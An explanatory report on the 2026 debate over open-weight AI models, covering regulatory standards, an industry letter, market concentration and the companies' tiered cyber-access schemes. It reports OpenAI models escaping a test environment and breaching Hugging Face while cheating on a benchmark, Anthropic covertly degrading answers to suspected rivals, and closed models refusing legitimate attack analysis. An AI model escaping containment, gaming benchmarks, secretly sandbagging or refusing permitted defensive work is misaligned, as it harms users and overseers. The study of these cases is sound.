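This disadvantage is real, but it does not show that the rules are unfair. If control over a model makes people safer, it is reasonable to ask more of a developer that gives up that control. The complaint is stronger when a rule requires one particular safeguard, such as monitoring users, even though others would work as well. The commentator lists several that do not require the developer to keep control of the model. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, businesses that build on a model can filter requests,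 banks can block payments, and companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers.

By August 2025, when the commentary appeared, companies tended to open models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI had just published the weights of GPT-OSS, two days before releasing GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta, long a champion of open models, had suggested it might keep its future "superintelligence" models to itself. The commentator warned that if this continued, workers and small businesses would have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, much as tenants under feudalism depended on their lords.

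The proposed remedy is a higher standard of evidence. Governments would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less costly means. To decide what is unacceptable, they would weigh proven risks against benefits, considering how likely and severe the harm is and how confident anyone can be in the estimates. The commentator thought the evidence in 2025 fell well short of this standard. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found it unclear whether AI helped cyber attackers more than defenders, and the commentator judged that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages.

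That judgement was out of date for hacking within a year. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Unless testing counts as use, the incident also undermines Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when somebody uses them.

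The investigation that followed, however, helped the case for openness. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic could have met this need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, but Hugging Face would have needed access before the attack or very soon after.

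The choice of standard decides cases like Wren's, where the first result was over the limit but within the margin of error. A regulator that had to be confident of a breach could not have blocked Wren.

A regulator that wrongly holds back a model can release it a year later, after users have lost a year's benefits, but nobody can recall released weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Strong evidence may also be hard to get for rare disasters, because testers cannot safely stage them. A standard that requires proof of harm will therefore work better for common frauds than for pandemics.

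The commentator partly answers this objection by suggesting that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as AISI, and document a release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Governments could also restrict technology with no plausible lawful use. These proposals are close to the mandatory tests that Amodei wants. The main remaining disagreement is over what to do when test results are unclear.

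### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 and reports of a possible ban on Chinese models, much of the technology industry publicly supported open weights. On 24 July Microsoft published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter it had organised, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The letter never mentions China, and Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, takes its title from that omission.

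The signatories make three main claims about power. First, they argue that letting many organisations build on advanced models will increase competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies, and lower prices. Second, they argue that open weights give customers control, since a business can keep its own data, adapt a model to its needs, and avoid being tied to one provider. Third, they warn that a few closed models would create "single points of failure", because closed systems can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and many users would suffer at once.

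The claims about competition and control are fairly well supported, and Amodei accepts many of them. The argument about failure is more mixed. If a hosted model goes down, everyone who relies on it has to stop work, while people with downloaded copies can carry on. But a popular open-weight model can also be a shared weak point, because every copy starts with the same flaws and nobody can make all its users install a fix.

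The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and practise against new threats. It also compares open weights to open-source software, which has often become more secure because people can inspect it. Huxiu objects that nobody can read a model's billions of numbers line by line, as a programmer reads source code. The letter therefore shows at most that open models are easier to test. That is still useful, because researchers with the weights can try modifications that an API would block.

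The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't say what evidence would make a restriction timely. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, but, as Huxiu complains, they don't say how to distinguish the two.

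The letter went out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French AI company Mistral. Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. On 25 July, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined that weekend. The trade publication PPC Land counted 77 in its report on Amodei's statement of 27 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft announced more than 270 on 3 August and has since closed the list. The final version includes Amazon, SpaceX and Databricks, but not Anthropic or Apple.

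These numbers show broad support in the industry, though they include some double counting. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, and so did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group they helped to found. The letter calls for restraint from governments but does not commit any signatory to publishing a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed.

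### What the companies stand to gain

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits if thousands of businesses run their own. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, it also has a defensive reason to support open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by making their own chips, and users of open models could replace some of that business. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reproduces a Financial Times passage in which a senior figure at a leading AI company gives a less charitable explanation, that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wants models to become interchangeable commodities so that Nvidia keeps the most valuable place in the industry.

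Other signatories have simpler motives. Replit sells a programming service that runs on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suspects it worries about a government deciding which models companies may offer.

Critics said Anthropic was protecting its own business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put the company's valuation at 965 billion dollars in May, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as Anthropic's largest investor, signed the open-weights letter. A company's business helps to predict its position, but nearly everyone in this dispute would profit from winning it, so their motives don't show who is right.

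The industry's support for open weights in America also depends heavily on Nvidia, which is awkward for a campaign against single points of failure. Huang resigned in November 2026, and one venture capitalist told the Financial Times that a less generous Nvidia could leave "a much more concentrated world of model providers". On 23 November the board announced that it would reinstate him. According to people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026), President Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models.

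### Dissidents and private computers

Alex Gladstein, who has spent two years with the Human Rights Foundation helping activists use AI, makes a different argument for open weights, based on human rights, in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, November 2026). Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident in a country such as Iran who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to a company's servers. A government can demand them from the company, or a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions stay there.

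Gladstein adds that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule. Activists he has worked with have used AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These projects show that AI is useful to activists, but some of the projects may not have needed an open model.

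Privacy is a strong reason to want models that run locally, because a company that promises not to look at users' questions may be unable to keep that promise if its government demands access. But Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants that activists need. The largest open models need specialised hardware that dissidents do not have at home. The models they can run are mostly small ones, which supporters of tiered access would leave open anyway.

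His argument does count against registration. Toh and Jain's scheme requires users of the middle tier to register, and a repressive government would want a list of people who have asked for a capable private model. As laptops improve and developers make small models more capable, more of the models that dissidents can run may fall into that tier.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an activist may have to rely on a model whose developer answers to an authoritarian state. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, offers a partial answer. DeepSeek's models censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but the search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of R1 to remove the censorship. Nobody outside the developer could have done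 this to a closed model. Stanley cautions that such repairs may be incomplete, especially if the developer left the forbidden material out of the training data.

### Researchers and the "permissioned frontier"

Researchers need access for other reasons. Andy Konwinski is a computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the July letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects to the assumption that central control is therefore safer. He argues that a few private companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced models and what they may research, which he calls a "permissioned frontier".

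His main example is a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026 and then reversed after criticism. Under the policy, Anthropic could quietly make a model's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing system. An affected researcher might have published faulty results without knowing why. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make that decision. If users had downloaded the weights, the developer could not have changed the answers in this way.

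He also argues that safety depends on outsiders finding mistakes, as it does in medicine and aviation. He points to the internet as a comparison, since its designers kept its basic protocols open so that people could build on them without permission. The comparison is weaker on cost, because anyone could write software for an open protocol cheaply, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. That is far more than the $100 million Howard expected any large company to be able to find, and universities have little hope of paying it.

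Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". This would be a shared institution with public and philanthropic funding, its own large computing facilities and access to the best models, so that scientists could do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest companies, but hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

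Published weights would help such a commons, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports the view that outsiders also need the training data to properly test or reproduce a developer's work. Closed developers could also lend the commons their best models without publishing them. The commons' scientists would then have the access they want, but they would still need the companies' permission unless the commons trained a frontier model itself.

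## The case that open weights alone do not spread power

Konwinski's research commons would need large computing facilities even if every developer published its weights. Other critics argue from this kind of dependence that supporters of tiers and of open weights disagree about who may have a model, but that the companies that own the chips, the data and the routes to customers keep their power either way.

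Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, applies the argument to two letters of July 2026 and concludes that neither letter's proposals would change who owns the infrastructure. The proposals in the industry's letter on open weights would spread customisable models through the economy. Employees of frontier AI companies asked in the other letter for help in slowing automated AI development, which could make the same few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

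### What openness provides

Widder, Whittaker and Myers West make the best-known academic version of this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They credit openness with transparency (outsiders can examine a system), reusability (they can use what someone else built) and extensibility (they can adapt it and build on it). After examining the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that an AI system needs, they conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in the industry.

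Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, restated the case in *Open Source* in February 2026. Whittaker (2026) grants that a factory may need a model on its own premises to keep its data confidential, and that being able to examine and extend a training dataset is very useful. But she argues that open models still take huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that the largest companies keep their distribution networks, economies of scale and ability to define tools and standards. Signal uses a small open model, which runs entirely on the phone, to find faces in photographs so that people can blur them. Whittaker says large language models are too big for that, so a messaging app that used one would have to send data elsewhere, even if the model were open.

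Widder and colleagues also make the stronger claim that companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase concentration. Their precedents come from software. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, pointed in an interview to IBM's billion-dollar investment in the open-source operating system Linux. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a US government agency, quotes an earlier paper in which Widder and colleagues argued that large companies can entrench themselves by setting development standards while outside contributors work for free. It also cites the view that Google and Facebook strengthened their positions by giving away TensorFlow and PyTorch, the frameworks with which most programmers build AI models. A company whose framework becomes standard can hire engineers who already know it and use improvements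 it did not pay for. But its rivals get the same tools free, so a popular framework is weak evidence that its maker gained power at their expense.

### Why a free model can enrich the seller next to it

The economics behind this position is older than AI. David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, argued in the 1980s that two things decide who profits from an invention. One is appropriability, or whether the inventor can stop the knowledge from leaking out. The other is complementary assets, the specialised facilities and skills that anyone needs to turn the invention into something customers will buy. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* describes how the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply this to AI. A developer that publishes weights gives up much of its appropriability, so more of the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary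 assets. They list six:

- computing power for training
- hardware and skill for running models
- large quantities of non-public training data
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- expertise in safety and governance
- data network effects, where people's use of a model generates information that improves it

Who gains when a model becomes free depends on competition among suppliers of computing power. Suppose a business would pay up to $100 to have a job done, the model's developer charges $40, and the computing power costs $20 to supply. If many suppliers compete, computing power sells for about $20 and the business pays about $60 in total. When the model becomes free, the business pays about $20 and saves $40. A single supplier could charge $60 for computing power before the model becomes free and $100 afterward. The business would pay $100 in total both times, and the supplier would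 take the $40 that used to go to the developer.

Real markets lie between these cases, but companies behave as though they understand the principle. NTIA cites an exchange from July 2023 in which a reporter asked why Microsoft was supporting Meta's free Llama model when it might reduce the value of Microsoft's partner OpenAI. A spokesperson replied that a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the preferred cloud platform for AI work.

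### A claims company downloads Kimi K3

Suppose a company that makes insurance-claims software wants to run Kimi K3. The download is free, but Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts the price of a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000, with a profit margin of 75 percent. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum would cost about $1.92 million, of which about $1.44 million is Nvidia's margin.

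Few small companies would pay that, so this one looks at renting. If a cloud provider charges $4 per chip per hour, 64 chips running all year cost about $2.24 million. Suppose the chips could process 100 million claims in that time, but the company has only 5 million.

cost per claim = yearly cost of the chips / (yearly capacity × share of capacity in use)

If the company ran the model itself, it would use 5 percent of the chips' capacity and pay about 45 cents per claim. A host that serves many customers and keeps the same chips 60 percent busy pays under 4 cents. It can charge the company 5 cents, or $250,000 a year, and still make a profit. The company therefore sends its claims to the host instead of running the free model itself. Its customers' data then passes through someone else's servers, so it loses one advantage of having the weights.

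The company can still move to another host that offers the same model if its current one raises the price to 8 cents. Competition between hosts can push the price down towards 4 cents, but they all need the same kind of chips, so only cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services or busier machines can lower it further.

A model small enough for one ordinary server would remove most of this dependence. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, thought the extent of large companies' advantage would depend on whether smaller organisations could make models good enough for most uses, even if they couldn't make the best ones. It seems quite likely that they could make one good enough to sort insurance claims.

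### Who owns the computing power

Estimates of Nvidia's position depend on what people count. Huxiu gives it about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. The gap probably arises because Google and Amazon use many of their chips in their own data centres, which adds to computing power but doesn't count as sales.

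Users of open weights have to run models but not train them, yet this may not give them more choice of chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance is spreading from training models to running them. Years of development on CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface, have also tied many data-centre operators to its chips, though this advantage is now fading, according to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026).

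The buyers of AI chips are concentrated too. Hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in its third quarter, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The rest came largely from AI laboratories and "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, but the share rose while capable open-weight models were becoming common, as Widder and colleagues would expect. Epoch AI also found that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading closed developers, depended almost entirely on these companies for computing power.

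The cloud services market as a whole is less lopsided. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for the third quarter of 2026, when customers spent $168 billion. Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, for a combined 61 percent. A year earlier they had 29, 20 and 13 percent, or 62 percent combined, so Google gained at Amazon's expense while the three companies' total share barely changed. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time.

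It is less clear whether all this entrenches unequal control. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, and Huxiu counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Nvidia could lose market share quickly. But if Google and Amazon gain that share, the five largest owners of computing power will have more control over it.

### Where the 88 percent comes from

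The market for the models themselves looks even more concentrated. Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection, which signed the July letter, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs in working products. He cited the figure as a reason to support open weights.

The figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures' report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). A research firm surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US enterprises for the report between 7 and 25 November 2025, asking what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by business size and checked them against published accounts. They put Anthropic at 40 percent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21.

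The 88 percent is an estimate of spending in one country, excluding consumers, and it was nine months old when Kostanyan quoted it. Because open models are cheap, their share of spending may also understate how much they are used. If a company sends half its requests to a closed model at $10 per batch and half to an open one at $1, the closed model gets 91 percent of the money. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, which ranked first in its survey.

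Other measurements differ. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, published its own usage data, and *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) gave Menlo's earlier estimates.

| Share of use or spending, percent | Menlo, 2023 | Menlo, mid-2025 | Menlo, November 2025 | Langfuse, October 2024 | Langfuse, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
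| OpenAI | 50 | 25 | 27 | 82.7 | 55.3 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 32 | 40 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Google | 7 | 20 | 21 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| The three together | 69 | 77 | 88 | 90.0 | 75.7 |

The two sources differ on which company leads and on the trend, with the three companies' combined share rising in Menlo's figures and falling in Langfuse's. A survey of 100 large-company executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also put OpenAI clearly first. All these sources show the same three companies well ahead. It is safe to say that three companies hold most of the American enterprise market, and 88 percent is one estimate of their share.

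### Lower prices and a way out

Supporters of open weights can accept most of this and still argue that a free model helps customers. NTIA made a version of this argument in 2024. It thought open weights were unlikely to much affect competition among the most advanced models, because training takes so much computing power, but could make the market for products built on those models more competitive. With an open model, a start-up pays less to get going, may find it easier to switch providers, and has some protection against a large developer that cuts off API access to a potential rival.

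Some companies already use this freedom. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for features its customers use, and that the programming company Cursor built an internal model on Qwen. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, a16z found that businesses had become much better at combining several models to balance cost and performance. Customers can also leave a provider, since OpenAI lost about half its share within two years in Menlo's figures.

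But most of them seem to have left one closed model for another. In the same survey, open models' share of the enterprise market fell from 19 percent to 11 percent in a year, and Chinese open models had only 1 percent. Tully and colleagues blame the fall partly on Meta, which had published no major new Llama model since April 2025. Azoulay and his co-authors had warned that relying on one company for openness was risky because it could change its mind.

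Evidence on prices is weaker. A credible threat to switch can lower a provider's prices even if nobody switches, so open models may have an effect despite their small market share. None of these surveys isolates that effect. Tully and colleagues found that buyers of the most advanced models, especially for coding, were not very sensitive to price and would pay more for better performance. A free model that is somewhat worse puts little pressure on that part of the market, though one that is nearly as good might put more. The surveys predate Kimi K3, which almost matched a leading closed model on one test of computer tasks, so the argument that open weights barely affect the top of the market is less secure than it was in 2024.

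### Competition law, public computing and data

People who doubt that openness is enough would act directly on the assets that stay concentrated. Competition authorities could start with cloud computing. NTIA cites a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that the big cloud companies are not required to host open models and may make rival models harder or more expensive to use than their own. Regulators could forbid such favouritism or make it cheaper for customers to switch clouds. In the example of the claims company, that would help keep the price near the host's costs.

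Azoulay and his co-authors agree with much of the diagnosis but are less enthusiastic about enforcement. They see nothing special about AI as an industry, and fear that early antitrust action could lock it into particular technologies while so much is uncertain. Azoulay recommends "watchful waiting". This was reasonable advice in 2024, but waiting becomes riskier if ownership of computing power keeps concentrating. A rule against favouritism in hosting also seems less likely to lock the industry in than breaking up a company.

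Public computing power would let universities and small companies train models as well as download them. Slater and Masiello explain that everyone who builds on Llama inherits the choices Meta made when it trained the model. They point to BLOOM, which researchers trained in 117 days on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. Frontier companies now spend far more. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the planned American programme for public AI research computing, sought $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, over a hundred times as much.

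A public programme could still do a lot with smaller models, and could host open models at cost. But it would probably have to buy many of its chips from Nvidia, so it would spread access to computing power without weakening the company that profits most from selling it.

Closed developers also have an advantage in data, because they can learn from their customers' conversations. The developers of open models, as NTIA notes, generally never see how people use them. A data protection law that stopped companies from reusing customers' conversations without real consent would reduce this advantage and have little effect on open developers. It would not take away what the leading companies have already learned. Giving customers the right to take their records to another provider would go further, since a business that switched could use its own history to fine-tune an open model.

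## How companies choose who may use restricted models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built models, or versions of models, that they withheld from most businesses because they were too helpful to anyone breaking into computer systems. Both companies decided for themselves who could use them. Anthropic began by picking a small group of organisations, while OpenAI invited people to apply. By the autumn both relied mainly on applications, identity checks and tiers of access.

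### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, and wanted the people responsible for important software to fix its vulnerabilities first.

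It named eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but they are not listed in the announcement. The only new applicants it offered a way to apply were people who maintain open-source software projects, through a programme called Claude for Open Source.

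Partners could use the model to scan their own software and open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic still decides who is admitted, but it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such projects, which is close to what Toh and Jain recommend.

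Organisations outside the group spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each had met the company's security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The newcomers included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which had been scarce in the first group.

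This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because a fix in widely used code protects everyone who runs it. But it favours large organisations, since an attack could ruin a town's water company while affecting far fewer than 100 million people. Outsiders also cannot check the estimates, because Anthropic did not publish the method or a full list of the newcomers with its announcement.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

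A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the two are the same model, but that Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 for help in a high-risk area of cybersecurity or biology, the safeguards block its answer. In most such cases a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Fortune (2026). Both new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

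The timing of Fable 5's release looks odd, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails. A simpler explanation may be that Fable 5 gives up a good deal of precision, whereas in June Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might also divert some legitimate security work. A company checking whether attackers could exploit a flaw in its own server may therefore get the same weaker model that an attacker would.

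People whose work doesn't involve hacking or biology lose very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific computer tasks. The difference comes from tasks that trigger the safeguards. Apart from an interruption that the US government ordered in June, the split has let Anthropic limit who may use the model for hacking and biology without limiting who may use it for other work.

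Biologists have had to wait longer for access than security teams. Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so when Anthropic described its support for scientists, researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus models. The company was then setting up a life sciences access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Researchers can now apply to this Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos-class abilities. The programme resembles the vetted research access that Özcan and colleagues proposed, except that researchers never receive the weights. Approval for security work does not remove the biology safeguards.

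### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the program's top tier. The program had previously offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Its rules are on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, which is much more specific than the Glasswing announcements.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software, responding to an attack or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they use specified account protections. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

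Red Team Access is for organisations that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Each organisation may give access to at most 75 people and must prove that it does this work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Reviews are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has made them slower.

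Anthropic's Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date for finishing the review.

Anthropic stores data from everyone in the programme by default to look for misuse, normally for 30 days with Mythos models, though some customers are exempt. In every tier, it forbids uses such as extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

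Applicants can now see roughly what they need, which they could not under Glasswing. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. Applicants who are refused can apply again after seven days, and the same company decides again.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier, with a pilot it described on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a maintainer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it and wants to attack it. A filter based only on the request will either help some attackers or obstruct some defenders. OpenAI therefore decided to check the person as well.

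On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, which the company would automate over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and is available only to vetted users in the highest tiers.

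*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, gives an example of what the tiers change. A user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in some web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the attack and a dummy server to try it on. If the user then asks it to attack a live website, it declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so the top tier mostly offered fewer refusals.

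The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and adults can apply as individuals. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and more advanced research. It is open only to organisations, though a few individuals have access as an exception. Even they need separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Blue members get fewer refusals on some models, but OpenAI says they get the same safeguards as the public on the recent GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since September they have needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports.

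When OpenAI decides whom to admit to Daybreak, it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A contract or purchase does not guarantee admission. A computer can compare a face with a passport, but somebody has to judge how much an applicant would contribute to cybersecurity. Making that judgment is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in April to avoid deciding centrally who may defend themselves.

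| | Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, since October 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic, later working with the US government | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Harm that an attack on the organisation's code could do; security requirements | Identity, type of work and account security; proof of expertise or authority for higher tiers | Identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity |
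| Number admitted | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | No total given; at most 75 users per organisation in the middle tier and 25 in the top one | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned in April |
| What the company logs | Not specified at launch | Prompts and answers, kept for 30 days with Mythos models unless exempt | Approval does not include an exemption from data storage |
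| Appeal against refusal | None described | None described; applicants can reapply after seven days | None described |
| When access widens | When safeguards are strong enough for general release | New models join the programme; no condition given for admitting more users | As identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring improve |

Kembery and Reed wanted developers to commit in advance to the conditions for widening access. The statements in the last row are only intentions, because nobody outside the companies could tell when safeguards or monitoring had become good enough.

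### What the partners found and what got fixed

The best results come from organisations that used the restricted model on their own software. The partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, when Anthropic published its first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may be due to differences in the code and Mozilla's added practice, though practice alone can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

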